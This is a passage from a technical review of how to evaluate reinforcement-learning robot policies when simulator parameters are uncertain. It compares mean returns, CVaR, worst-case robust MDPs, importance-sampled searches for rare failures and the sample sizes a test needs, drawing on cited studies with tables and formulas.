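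They also ran three of the policies on a real robot, with 15 trials per policy on each surface. All three always succeeded on flat ground, where PPO collected the most reward per second and the most cautious policy the least. On a ramp, PPO succeeded in 30% of trials, the most cautious policy in 55%, and the policy trained with 25% CVaR succeeded in 70%. The most cautious policy took such short steps that it sometimes failed to climb the ramp. On artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath, the most cautious policy stayed on its feet most often, in 85% of trials against 60% and 55% for the others, a lead of only about four trials.

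Zeng and Dixit then had the robot try the three policies in turn and choose the one with the highest average return. On the grass, this eliminated the most cautious policy, under which the robot had fallen least often, because it had collected slightly less reward per second than the others. Falls affected the selection only through their effect on the reward. Zeng and Dixit list this as a limitation of their method.

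### When distributions cannot rank two policies

A team that has to install one policy needs a decision, and two plotted curves do not always provide one. They do when one policy's distribution beats the other's at every score. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, use this test, which is known as stochastic ordering. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the cumulative distributions of the returns of two policies, the first policy is preferable when

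$$F_1(x) \le F_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

On a plot, the first curve never rises above the second. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues also calculate a bound on the whole curve that holds at a chosen confidence level, so a comparison can account for a small number of rollouts.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a classical result that one policy passes this test against another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that never decreases as the return rises. Its mean return is therefore at least as high too. Owners who disagree about how bad a low return is can still agree on the choice, provided that none of them prefers a lower return to a higher one.

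The condition seldom holds, as on the benchmarks that Agarwal and colleagues examined. Seven of the eight EPOpt policies beat the policy trained in one simulator at all six published percentiles. But in all 28 possible pairs of EPOpt policies, each policy beats the other at some percentile. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) analyzed a competition between programs that solve logic problems, with a similar result. The winner was better across the whole distribution than only two of its rivals, which had ranked 8th and 16th.

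Some crossings are too small to matter. EPOpt with ε = 0.3 beats EPOpt with ε = 0.75 by 1,064 points at the 25th percentile and also leads at the 5th, 10th and 50th. It trails by 9 points at the 75th and 35 at the 90th. Few owners would hesitate to choose ε = 0.3, and the differences at the 75th and 90th percentiles may well be noise.

Other crossings reflect a real choice, as between ε = 1 and ε = 0.1. The first is better by 175 points at the median, and the second by 1,295 at the 25th percentile. No plot can say how much an owner should care about each. But the percentiles do narrow the question. The policy with ε = 1 leads by 161 points on the mean and falls short of 2,500 at least 15 percentage points more often. An extra penalty of

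$$\frac{161}{0.15} \approx 1{,}070$$

for each such failure is therefore enough to put ε = 0.1 ahead. That is about a third of the return from a good rollout. An owner whose robot needs a repair after most falls can stop there, without working out the exact cost of the repair.

Engineers who report the whole distribution can still run a formal test. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure that runs two policies side by side and stops as soon as there is enough evidence that the new one has the higher mean score. The distribution of scores can be "possibly complicated", but the procedure compares only the means, which is what a yes-or-no decision requires. It accepts any score between 0 and 1, so an engineer can convert each return into a utility that penalizes failures and compare the mean utilities.

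Snyder and colleagues also found that, with scores for partial progress, their procedure could distinguish two policies using up to 50% fewer rollouts than the best sequential methods for success-or-failure results. A success rate leaves out partial progress, so a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both score zero.

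## The case for the worst case over a set of simulators

The mean, the percentiles, CVaR and the failure probability all depend on how likely each simulator is, and engineers often don't know those probabilities. For example, a delivery robot's manual may permit loads of 0 to 4 kg, but nobody knows how heavily customers will load it. Some engineers therefore judge a policy by its lowest return in the permitted set, which requires bounds but no probabilities. Policy A from the toy example then scores 0 and policy B scores 93. Policy A would still score 0 if it failed in only one simulator out of a million.

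### A game against Nature

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task with many steps. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In a robust Markov decision process, the engineer knows only that these probabilities belong to some set $\mathcal{P}$, called the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the problem as a game. The engineer picks a policy, and then an adversary called Nature picks the member of $\mathcal{P}$ that hurts it most. If each simulator $p$ in the permitted set counts as one member, a fixed policy is worth

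$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}[G \mid p]$$

The expectation averages over chance within each simulator, so the worst case is the expected return in the worst simulator, not the return in the unluckiest rollout. Robust control applies the same idea to equations of motion. A typical result is a proof that an aircraft stays stable for every parameter value within given bounds.

### ρ-robustness, a worst case on a grid

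Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, define a version for two parameters. They multiply a simulated robot's mass and friction by 11 factors each, from 0.2 to 1.8, which gives a grid of 121 simulators with the nominal one, $p_0$, in the center. The distance of a simulator from the center, $d(p, p_0)$, is the number of grid steps in mass or in friction, whichever is larger. The simulators at distance ρ therefore form a square ring. They average the policy's return in each simulator and take the lowest average in the ring:

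$$\rho\text{-robustness} = \min_{p\,:\,d(p,\,p_0)=\rho} \mathbb{E}[G \mid p]$$

One of their tasks is to balance a pole on a moving cart. They compared PPO with a modified version that, during training, values each state by the worst state close to it and penalizes value estimates that change too steeply. These are the results for one setting of the modified method:

| Distance ρ | Most extreme factor | Simulators in ring | PPO | Modified PPO |
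|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 498 | 498 |
| 1 | 0.84 or 1.16 | 8 | 499 | 498 |
| 2 | 0.68 or 1.32 | 16 | 498 | 498 |
| 3 | 0.52 or 1.48 | 24 | 470 | 494 |
| 4 | 0.36 or 1.64 | 32 | 252 | 390 |
| 5 | 0.20 or 1.80 | 40 | 223 | 357 |

Both methods cope with changes of about 30%, but PPO deteriorates faster beyond that. The size of the gap is much less certain. The modified method has a setting for how far away it looks for bad states, and the five values tried for it scored 215, 357, 143, 314 and 250 at distance 5. Chance probably explains much of this erratic pattern, because each score averages only four training runs. Picking the best of the five on the test grid also means that the test simulators are no longer held out. The results table adds some doubt too, because its caption describes the entries as averages over a ring, whereas the formula takes a minimum.

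The lowest of several measured averages also tends to be below the lowest true average. If all 40 simulators in the outer ring had the same true average, the lowest of the 40 measured averages would typically be about two standard errors below it. This bias is smaller in the inner rings because they contain fewer simulators, so some of the decline with distance can be noise.

The same measure was also applied to a simulated four-legged robot with up to 4.5 kg added to or removed from its body. For a bounding gait, one of the five policies tested had the best score at distances 0, 1 and 2, but at distance 3 it scored 3.1, the lowest of the five, while PPO scored 9.0. An engineer would therefore rank this policy first with the bounds at distance 2, which corresponds to 3 kg, but last with the bounds at 4.5 kg.

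### RRLS and the gap between average and minimum

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark built around worst-case scores. It has six simulated tasks, including the hopper, each with ready-made uncertainty sets in which one or two parameters vary. Five of the tasks also have a set in which three vary. In the hopper's largest set, friction and torso mass each range from 0.1 to 3, and thigh mass ranges from 0.1 to 4. The benchmark runs the policy several times at every point on an even grid over the set and reports both the average and the minimum.

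Zouitine and colleagues trained policies on five of the tasks, with ten training runs per method. Among their methods, domain randomization trains on randomly drawn simulators and maximizes the average return, while M2TD3 trains against an adversary that chooses the parameters.

| Task | Average, randomization | Average, M2TD3 | Minimum, randomization | Minimum, M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 7,501 | 5,577 | 20 | 2,323 |
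| Half-cheetah | 6,170 | 4,001 | 2,211 | 2,032 |
| Hopper | 1,688 | 1,193 | 245 | 274 |
| Humanoid standing up | 110,940 | 109,598 | 64,887 | 71,901 |
| Walker | 4,611 | 4,311 | 1,318 | 2,214 |

Randomization has the better average on all five tasks, and M2TD3 has the better minimum on four. The ant shows most clearly why the minimum is worth looking at, because randomization's average is a third higher than M2TD3's, but its policies earn almost nothing in at least one of the permitted simulators. On the hopper, both minima are so low that they hardly distinguish the methods, and perhaps no policy could do well in the hardest of those simulators. The other differences between minima are small compared with the variation between training runs.

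Several recent papers train for the worst case but report averages. *RobustRLlib* (Chen and colleagues) states the worst-case objective but ranks methods by mean scores. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) plots the average return against one physical parameter at a time. Each curve shows the lowest average return as that parameter varies, but not the result when two parameters are unfavorable together. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies two parameters at once, on a grid of 225 simulators with factors from 0.1 to 4.5. Returns drop sharply when both factors go well beyond the training range, but the summary score is the mean over the grid. Reporting the minimum as well would have required no more rollouts.

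*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports a worst-case test as well as averages. The test freezes the trained policy and trains a new adversary against it, so the policy cannot benefit from having adapted to the adversary used in training.

### Why the lowest sampled return is not the worst case

If a policy fails only when mass and friction are both in the lowest tenth of their ranges, the failure region covers 1% of the permitted set, and a test of 100 simulators drawn uniformly at random will miss it 37% of the time. If failure requires four parameters to be in their lowest tenths, the region covers 0.01% and the same test will miss it 99% of the time. The lowest sampled return also tends to fall as the sample grows, so minima from samples of different sizes aren't comparable.

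A grid covers the set evenly but quickly becomes too large. With 11 values per parameter, two parameters need 121 simulators, three need 1,331, and ten need about 26 billion. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) scores its policies on a grid, but it uses a search algorithm to find bad simulators during training because grids do not scale.

Testing only the extreme combinations, as Yonezawa and colleagues did with their powertrains, takes less computation, but the worst case may lie between the extremes. For example, in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, the simulated walker did better with its inertia multiplied by 0.5 than by 0.6. The same paper warns that the worst case can lie between the models in any finite sample.

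The worst case can also be hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that even for a fixed policy, deciding whether the worst-case return is below a given number can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems grow. The proof uses a map of towns joined by one-way roads, where a traveler earns a reward on each visit to the home town. In the worst case, the probabilities of taking each road keep the traveler away for as long as possible. If the map allows a round trip through every town exactly once, that trip is the worst case, and finding out whether the map allows one is a classic hard problem.

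The worst case is easy to compute if the simulator's parameters can vary independently from state to state, a condition known as rectangularity. Physical parameters violate this condition, because a robot's torso weighs the same in every posture. Assuming rectangularity anyway would allow the torso to be heavy at takeoff and light on landing, so the result could be much too pessimistic. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that without rectangularity, the problem is hard even for sets with flat sides. A good approximation may still be possible for two or three parameters, where searching a fine grid is computationally feasible.

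### A satellite with 17 uncertain parameters

Aerospace engineers have worked on this problem for decades. Their usual test is Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the simulator many times with randomly drawn parameters. The main worst-case alternative is μ-analysis. The number μ measures how fragile a feedback system is, and 1/μ is the size of the smallest parameter change that makes it unstable. Computing μ exactly is also NP-hard, but engineers can usually find close upper and lower bounds.

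In *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ*, Roos, Biannic and Evain (2022) compared random sampling with a worst-case search on a model of a satellite with sloshing fuel and flexible solar panels. The model has 17 uncertain parameters, each varying by up to 11% from its nominal value. The measure was the largest amplification, at any frequency, from a disturbance to the satellite's pointing error. For the nominal satellite it was 0.0101. Random sampling took 1,300 seconds for 100,000 draws, and the worst draw gave 0.0111, which looks harmless. The worst-case search took nine seconds and found a combination of parameter values that gave 0.0289. At the frequency of that peak, the pointing error was about 30 times the nominal error and 15 times that of the worst random draw.

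The search could not measure how likely the combination was, so Roos and colleagues then used probabilistic μ-analysis, which they place between Monte Carlo simulation and worst-case μ-analysis. It divides the set of parameter values into boxes and uses bounds to classify each box as certainly acceptable, certainly unacceptable or undecided. It then keeps splitting the undecided boxes until little probability remains in them. After about 100 seconds, 99.999% of the probability was in boxes where the amplification around the dangerous frequency was certainly no worse than nominal. The remaining 0.001% was undecided, so the probability of a degraded satellite is at most one in 100,000.

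These guarantees require linear equations of motion whose coefficients are polynomials or ratios of polynomials in the parameters. A hopper that strikes the ground and is controlled by a neural network does not meet these conditions, so robot-learning researchers cannot apply the method unchanged.

### Excessive caution and invented probabilities

Roos and colleagues say that worst-case analysis can rule out a good design because of an event that will almost certainly never happen. Han, He and Liu (2026) similarly write in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that focusing exclusively on the worst case often produces overly conservative policies. In an extreme example from the RRLS results, the adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues raised the minimum on the half-cheetah from −546 to −212 compared with ordinary training, but cut the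 average from 2,351 to 207.

Some of this caution comes from using policies that cannot learn during a rollout. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, where only one leads to a reward and it is unknown which. A policy without memory can guarantee at most half the rewards on average, by choosing at random every time. A policy with memory can try one action and use the result to collect every reward after the first attempt, so its worst case is nearly as good as its best.

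Defenders of the worst case can reply that the probabilities are often invented. The figure of one in 100,000 assumes that the 17 parameters are independent and that every value in the range is equally likely. With a bell curve of variance 0.2 (on a scale where the range runs from −1 to 1), the limit falls by a factor of more than 500. Computation can't show which distribution is right. Independence is doubtful too, since the slosh parameters probably change with the amount of fuel in the tank.

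But bounds can be just as arbitrary. Roos and colleagues tested variations of 11% after finding that the satellite was guaranteed to stay stable up to 11.34%, so the range seems to reflect the controller's tolerance more than knowledge of the satellite. In RRLS, the hopper's default torso mass is 3.53, which is outside the permitted range of 0.1 to 3. A badly chosen bound can distort a minimum more than a mean, as with the four-legged robot whose ranking went from first to last. The worst case is most convincing when something real enforces the bounds, such as a rated load or a mechanical stop, and when a single failure would be intolerable.

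### CVaR as a limited worst case

An engineer who has rough probabilities but doesn't fully trust them can use CVaR. It has a second definition, known as its dual form, which Foffano and colleagues use to train robust policies. For $N$ equally likely simulators with one return each, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i G_i \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

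Here an adversary replaces each original probability, $1/N$, with a new one, $w_i$, that is at most $1/\alpha$ times as large.

For policy A, with 100 simulators and $\alpha = 0.1$, each simulator starts with a probability of 1%, and the adversary can raise it to up to 10%. The adversary does the most harm by putting 10% on each of the ten simulators with the lowest returns, which uses up all the probability. The mean is then the average of those ten returns, which is 50, the same as the CVaR found before.

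| Level α | Largest increase in probability | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 95 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 90 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 50 | 93 |
| 0.05 | 20 times | 0 | 93 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the adversary can change nothing, and CVaR is the mean. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it could put all the probability on one simulator, and CVaR would be the minimum. In between, CVaR is the lowest the mean could be if the assumed probabilities were wrong by at most a given factor. A's lead over B is fragile and disappears once failures are 1.4 times as common as in the test, because a failure rate of 7% lowers A's mean to 93.

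The adversary can only reweight simulators that are in the test. Multiplying a probability of zero by ten still gives zero, so CVaR offers no protection against a load that the tester left out.

Han and colleagues point out that any other risk measure that satisfies a short list of consistency conditions also equals the worst expected value over some set of probabilities. They propose applying two measures in turn, one to the randomness within each model and one to the uncertainty about which model is right. For the two hypothetical hoppers with identical pooled returns, one could average the returns within each simulator and then take CVaR at 50% across simulators. This gives a score of 0 to the hopper that fails in particular simulators and 50 to the one that fails by chance.

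## The case for searching for rare failures

CVaR, the minimum and a plot of all the returns can reflect only the failures that occur in the test. If a policy fails in one rollout in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random simulators has a 99% chance of containing no failures. The plotted distribution then looks like that of a policy that never fails. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* that rare but serious failures can persist in walking robots even when average performance is high.

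Some engineers therefore search for failures by choosing test cases where the policy seems most likely to fail. Unlike worst-case analysis, a search can account for how likely each simulator is and estimate how often the policy would fail in random tests.

### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 rollouts

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how much searching for failures can help with learned policies. They tested policies on two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid must stay standing and fails if its head drops below 0.7 meters. In the other, a car must follow a track without hitting a wall.

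Uesato and colleagues varied the starting conditions of their test cases but kept physical constants such as mass and friction the same. The humanoid started each rollout in a different pose, and the car drove on a track whose shape depended on 12 random numbers. In principle the method also works for perturbed simulators, because an engineer can treat an uncertain mass as a part of the starting state that stays constant during the rollout, as Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. But the large savings that Uesato and colleagues found were in tests that varied only poses and tracks.

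The median humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 random rollouts. Training it took slightly under 300,000 rollouts, so a team that ran as many random tests would still have about a 7% chance of seeing no falls.

Finding falls faster requires predicting which starting poses are dangerous. Learning this from the finished policy would take many falls, and each takes 110,000 rollouts to find. Earlier versions of the policy fall much more often, and training already produces those falls. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the last 200,000 training rollouts to predict the chance of a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions.

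Failure predictions based on earlier policies can guide the search if the finished policy falls from similar poses, only less often. Even if every predicted probability is ten times too high, the search is unaffected because the poses stay in the same order.

The search draws 10,000 random poses and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall. This takes little compute because it only requires running the predictor. The policy then runs once from that pose, and the search repeats with new poses until the policy falls. For driving, the search picks from 1,000 tracks at a time. The table gives the median over five policies for each task, with the range in parentheses.

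| Task | Random rollouts to find a failure | Guided rollouts to find a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |

For the humanoid, the guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Picking from 1,000 poses at a time instead of 10,000 raised the median number of rollouts from 33 to 173, still less than 0.2% of the 110,000 for random testing.

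Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the poses that had caused falls during training, starting with the most recent. This method took a median of 10,000 rollouts to find a fall. It found none for one of the five policies, since a policy can learn to handle the poses it has practiced and still fall from others.

### Turning guided tests into a failure probability

A guided test concentrates on dangerous cases, so its raw failure rate is too high. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to cases that the test draws too often. Let $\rho(x)$ be the original probability of test case $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the guided test. After $N$ rollouts, the estimated failure probability is

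$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i\,C_i \quad\text{with}\quad W_i = \frac{\rho(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average because $q$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat P] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{\rho(x)}{q(x)}\,P(\text{failure}\mid x) = \sum_x \rho(x)\,P(\text{failure}\mid x)$$

This requires $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever the policy can fail.

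Suppose a hopper falls only in simulators with both a heavy torso and a slippery floor. These simulators make up 1% of the perturbation distribution, and the hopper falls in 2% of its rollouts in them, so its true failure probability is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. An engineer runs 1,000 rollouts, half of them in these simulators.

| Simulators | Original share | Share of test | Weight | Rollouts | Expected failures |
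|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and slippery | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 10 |
| All others | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 0 |

With ten failures, the unweighted failure rate is 1%, which is 50 times too high. The weighted estimate, 10 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.02%, is correct. A random test of the same size would have an 82% chance of containing no failures.

Uesato and colleagues use their predictor to choose which cases to test. They draw a random case and keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is its predicted chance of failure. A case with 100 times the predicted risk of another is therefore ten times as likely to be kept. They prove that the square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. Drawing cases in proportion to $f(x)$ would test too few moderately risky cases, and each failure among those would then have a very large weight in the estimate.

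They measured how many rollouts it takes to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. For the humanoid, random testing needed about 510,000 rollouts and guided testing 15,000. For driving, random testing needed 11,000 and guided testing 750. The reduction is smaller than for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover all the common ways of failing.

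The weights also work for quantities other than the failure probability. To estimate the return distribution, the engineer adds up the weights of all rollouts with a return of $g$ or less:

$$\hat F(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,G_i\le g} W_i$$

A guided test can therefore fill in the far lower tail of the plot, where a random test of the same size would have few points or none.

### Choosing among 50 humanoid policies

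Teams often have to pick one policy from many saved during training. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at regular intervals. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing quickly produced falls in the weaker ones, and the policy selected this way was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

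Average return usually rises during training, but the failure probability of these policies went up and down, so picking the latest version would not have solved the problem. Uesato and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to training on random rollouts, which contain so few falls that the policy hardly learns to avoid them.

### When the predictor misses a type of failure

A guided estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a single test can be far off. Suppose the hopper in the example also falls in one in 5,000 rollouts in all the other simulators, for a reason the predictor misses. Its true failure probability is then about 0.04%. In roughly 90% of tests, the 500 rollouts in the other simulators contain no falls, and the estimate is about 0.02%, half the true value. In most of the remaining tests, a single fall with a weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.22%, more than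 five times the true value.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested a pendulum that can fall to the left or right, with a true failure probability of about two in 100,000. The cross-entropy method, a standard way of steering tests towards failures, found only the falls to one side. Over ten trials of 50,000 rollouts each, its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54% too low, and they varied so little that repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

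Their own method trains a neural network to choose a disturbance at every step of the rollout, based on the pendulum's current state. It found falls in both directions, and its estimates were off by an average of 6%. On three other systems, including aircraft collision avoidance, the average error was between 9% and 18%, compared with 28% to 74% for random testing. The method could still miss a failure type, but these results show that a more flexible search can cover several.

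*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the usual error estimate can hide missed failures. In its example, each test case is a single number $X$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if $X$ is above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$. The guided test instead draws $X$ from a normal distribution centered on $\gamma$, so it finds the failures above $\gamma$ but almost never those below $-k\gamma$. With $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 0.75$, the estimate settles near 0.003%, while the true failure probability is 0.14%, more than 40 times higher. The estimate's true variance is enormous, but the variance measured in the test looks reasonable because the missed failures aren't in the sample.

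This weakens one of Uesato and colleagues' arguments for their results, that their predictor must cover all the failure types because the variance would otherwise explode. Their comparison of the humanoid estimates with the result of 20 million random rollouts is a better reason for confidence. An estimate that missed half of the failures would still be within a factor of three of that result, but guided testing also did better than random testing when they used narrower limits.

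To limit the damage, Uesato and colleagues designed their humanoid predictor to give higher failure probabilities for poses unlike those in its training data. They also suggest running a random test of equal size alongside the guided one, and using the random test's result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

Dietrich and colleagues mix random cases into the guided test. If a share $\alpha$ of the cases comes from the predictor and the rest from the original distribution, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With half of each, the largest possible weight is 2. They use this limit to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability that holds at a chosen confidence level, even if the predictor is poor:

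$$\hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the weighted outcomes and $1-\beta$ is the confidence level. In a test of a car's automatic braking, this bound approached the true failure probability faster than the usual bound for random tests as the number of rollouts grew.

The guarantee takes many rollouts when failures are rare. At 95% confidence with $\alpha = 0.5$, the last term alone is about $17/N$, so showing that the failure probability is below one in 10,000 requires at least 170,000 rollouts. About 30,000 random rollouts without a failure would show the same. The mixed test makes more sense when the engineer wants a tight bound and the policy fails often enough that a random test would also contain failures.

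Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure and estimate the probability of that region, so the result may be too high but should not be too low. Their guarantee requires that making a test case more extreme never turns a failure into a success. Robots can easily violate this condition, as the walker with reduced inertia did.

### A four-legged robot on uneven ground

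Researchers now use guided testing on newer robot policies. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a walking policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation. Four parameters, each with ten values, set the position, width and height of bumps and hollows in the ground, giving 10,000 combinations. The robot failed if it fell, hit its body or thighs hard, got stuck, or ran out of time.

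A neural network predicted how dangerous each bump would be in the robot's current state, and the test used these predictions to choose bumps. Because the test could choose a new bump at every step, a rollout's weight was the product of its steps' weights. He and colleagues compared the original policy with an improved version that switches to a second policy when the predicted risk is high. They had trained the second policy mainly on situations that the network predicted to be dangerous.

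| Policy | Guided rollouts | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 119,990 | 0.0358% (one in 2,800) |
| Improved | 120,000 | 0.0147% (one in 6,800) |

The original policy would fail about 43 times in 120,000 random rollouts. In the guided test it failed at least 681 times, counting only the rollouts in which the improved version succeeded. The improved version also failed in 335 rollouts in which the original had succeeded, which a comparison of the two failure probabilities alone would not show.

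The same predictor selected the training data, triggered the switch between policies, and selected the test cases. If it misses a type of failure, the second policy gets little training on it, the robot doesn't switch in time, and the test seldom includes it. The test chooses bumps at random when the predictor rates all of them as fairly safe, but when it rates any of them as dangerous, only 1% of the choices are random. A dangerous bump that it misses can then have a weight of up to 100 in a single step. An independent predictor for the final test would have made the result more convincing.

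He and colleagues also used weighted tests on a physical robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. In 50 trials, with the objects in different positions, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 6.2–16.7% and 1.3–6.6%. The uneven weights reduce how much the trials reveal, which engineers often summarize with the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

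The effective sample size would be 50 if all the weights were equal, and here it is 12.4. This is only a rule of thumb, since a good guided test has uneven weights by design, but it is a useful warning that 50 trials may be much less informative than they seem.

### Searches that give no probability

Many searches only produce examples of failure. In adaptive stress testing, a well-known method, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning disturbs the system, trying to cause the most likely failure it can. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an early use of the method to search for the flight paths most likely to end in a mid-air collision despite a prototype warning system. The probability of a collision may be higher than the probability of the most likely path, because many other paths may also lead to one. Delecki and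 colleagues add that such searches tend to settle on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative neural network to reproduce the whole range of failures. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy method missed two groups of collisions that were common in random tests.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that searching for failures by following the return downwards gives little guidance when the policy is well trained. In the cart-and-pole task, for example, every successful rollout has the same return, so the return can't distinguish a near miss from an easy success. They instead start with the cases that an engineer would expect to be hardest, such as a cart that is already moving fast, and spread further tests evenly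 over the rest. This cut the testing effort needed to find a first failure by more than half compared with random testing. The gain is much smaller than the factor of 3,100 for the humanoid, but the method needs no training records.

Searches can also find failures that hardly matter. A robot may fail because a cup is out of reach, or because the simulator handles an unusual collision badly. Uesato and colleagues guarded against impossible cases by taking their starting poses from successful rollouts of another policy, so a humanoid could stay standing from every pose. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) repairs invalid scenes before testing a robot in them, and favors scenes near the limit of the robot's abilities over scenes where it always fails.

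With importance weights, a very unlikely failure adds little to the estimated probability of failure. Without them, an engineer must choose how strongly the search should favor likely cases. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a setting that made the test cases for a commercial driving system more probable also made collisions rarer, bringing the results closer to those of random testing.

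An unweighted search can still be enough for a team that wants to repair its policy. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) look for many different failures instead of estimating the probability of failure. With the same number of tests on the system of interest, they found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods did. A team repairing its policy can add such cases to the training data, but it needs a new random or weighted test to find out how often the repaired policy fails.

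## How many simulators a test needs

A test without failures is stronger evidence that a policy is reliable when it includes more simulators. Suppose a team repairs its policy, runs it in 300 new random simulators and sees no failures. A policy that fails in one simulator out of 300 would still produce this result 37% of the time.

### What a test without failures rules out

If a policy fails in a share $\varepsilon$ of all simulators, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn ones contain no failure is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. An engineer who wants this chance to be at most $\delta$ needs

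$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

A clean test of that size then excludes a failure probability of $\varepsilon$ or more at confidence level $1-\delta$.

| Failure probability to exclude | Simulators at 95% confidence | Simulators at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

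At 95% confidence, a test needs about $3/\varepsilon$ simulators. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra simulators, but ruling out failures that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

The confidence level describes the test procedure. If many teams each tested a policy that fails in exactly 1% of simulators, about 5% of them would see no failures in 299 simulators. A clean result does not mean that a particular policy has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how good such policies usually are.

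Insisting on zero failures also rejects many good policies. One that fails in 0.5% of simulators, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 of them without a failure. The engineer can allow a few failures in a larger test instead. Vincent and colleagues give the general rule: after $k$ failures in $n$ rollouts, the upper bound on the failure probability is

$$\bar q = \max\{\,q : \Pr(\text{at most } k \text{ failures in } n \text{ rollouts} \mid q) \ge \delta\,\}$$

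With $k=0$ this is the rule above. The next table shows tests that all exclude a failure probability above 1% at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Simulators | Chance that a policy failing in 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

Vincent and colleagues checked the rule on the ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They required the torso to stay within a set height range in at least 70% of rollouts, and allowed at most a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a policy. They generated 20 policies from random actions and tested each one 1,000 times, with ten rollouts per test. The acceptance rates closely matched the formula, and no policy below the 70% requirement passed more than 20% of its tests.

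### The lowest return in the sample

The same count applies to the lowest return in a test. *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) derives explicit sample sizes for control systems with random parameters. The paper reports that the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the chosen accuracy and is much smaller than classical results suggested.

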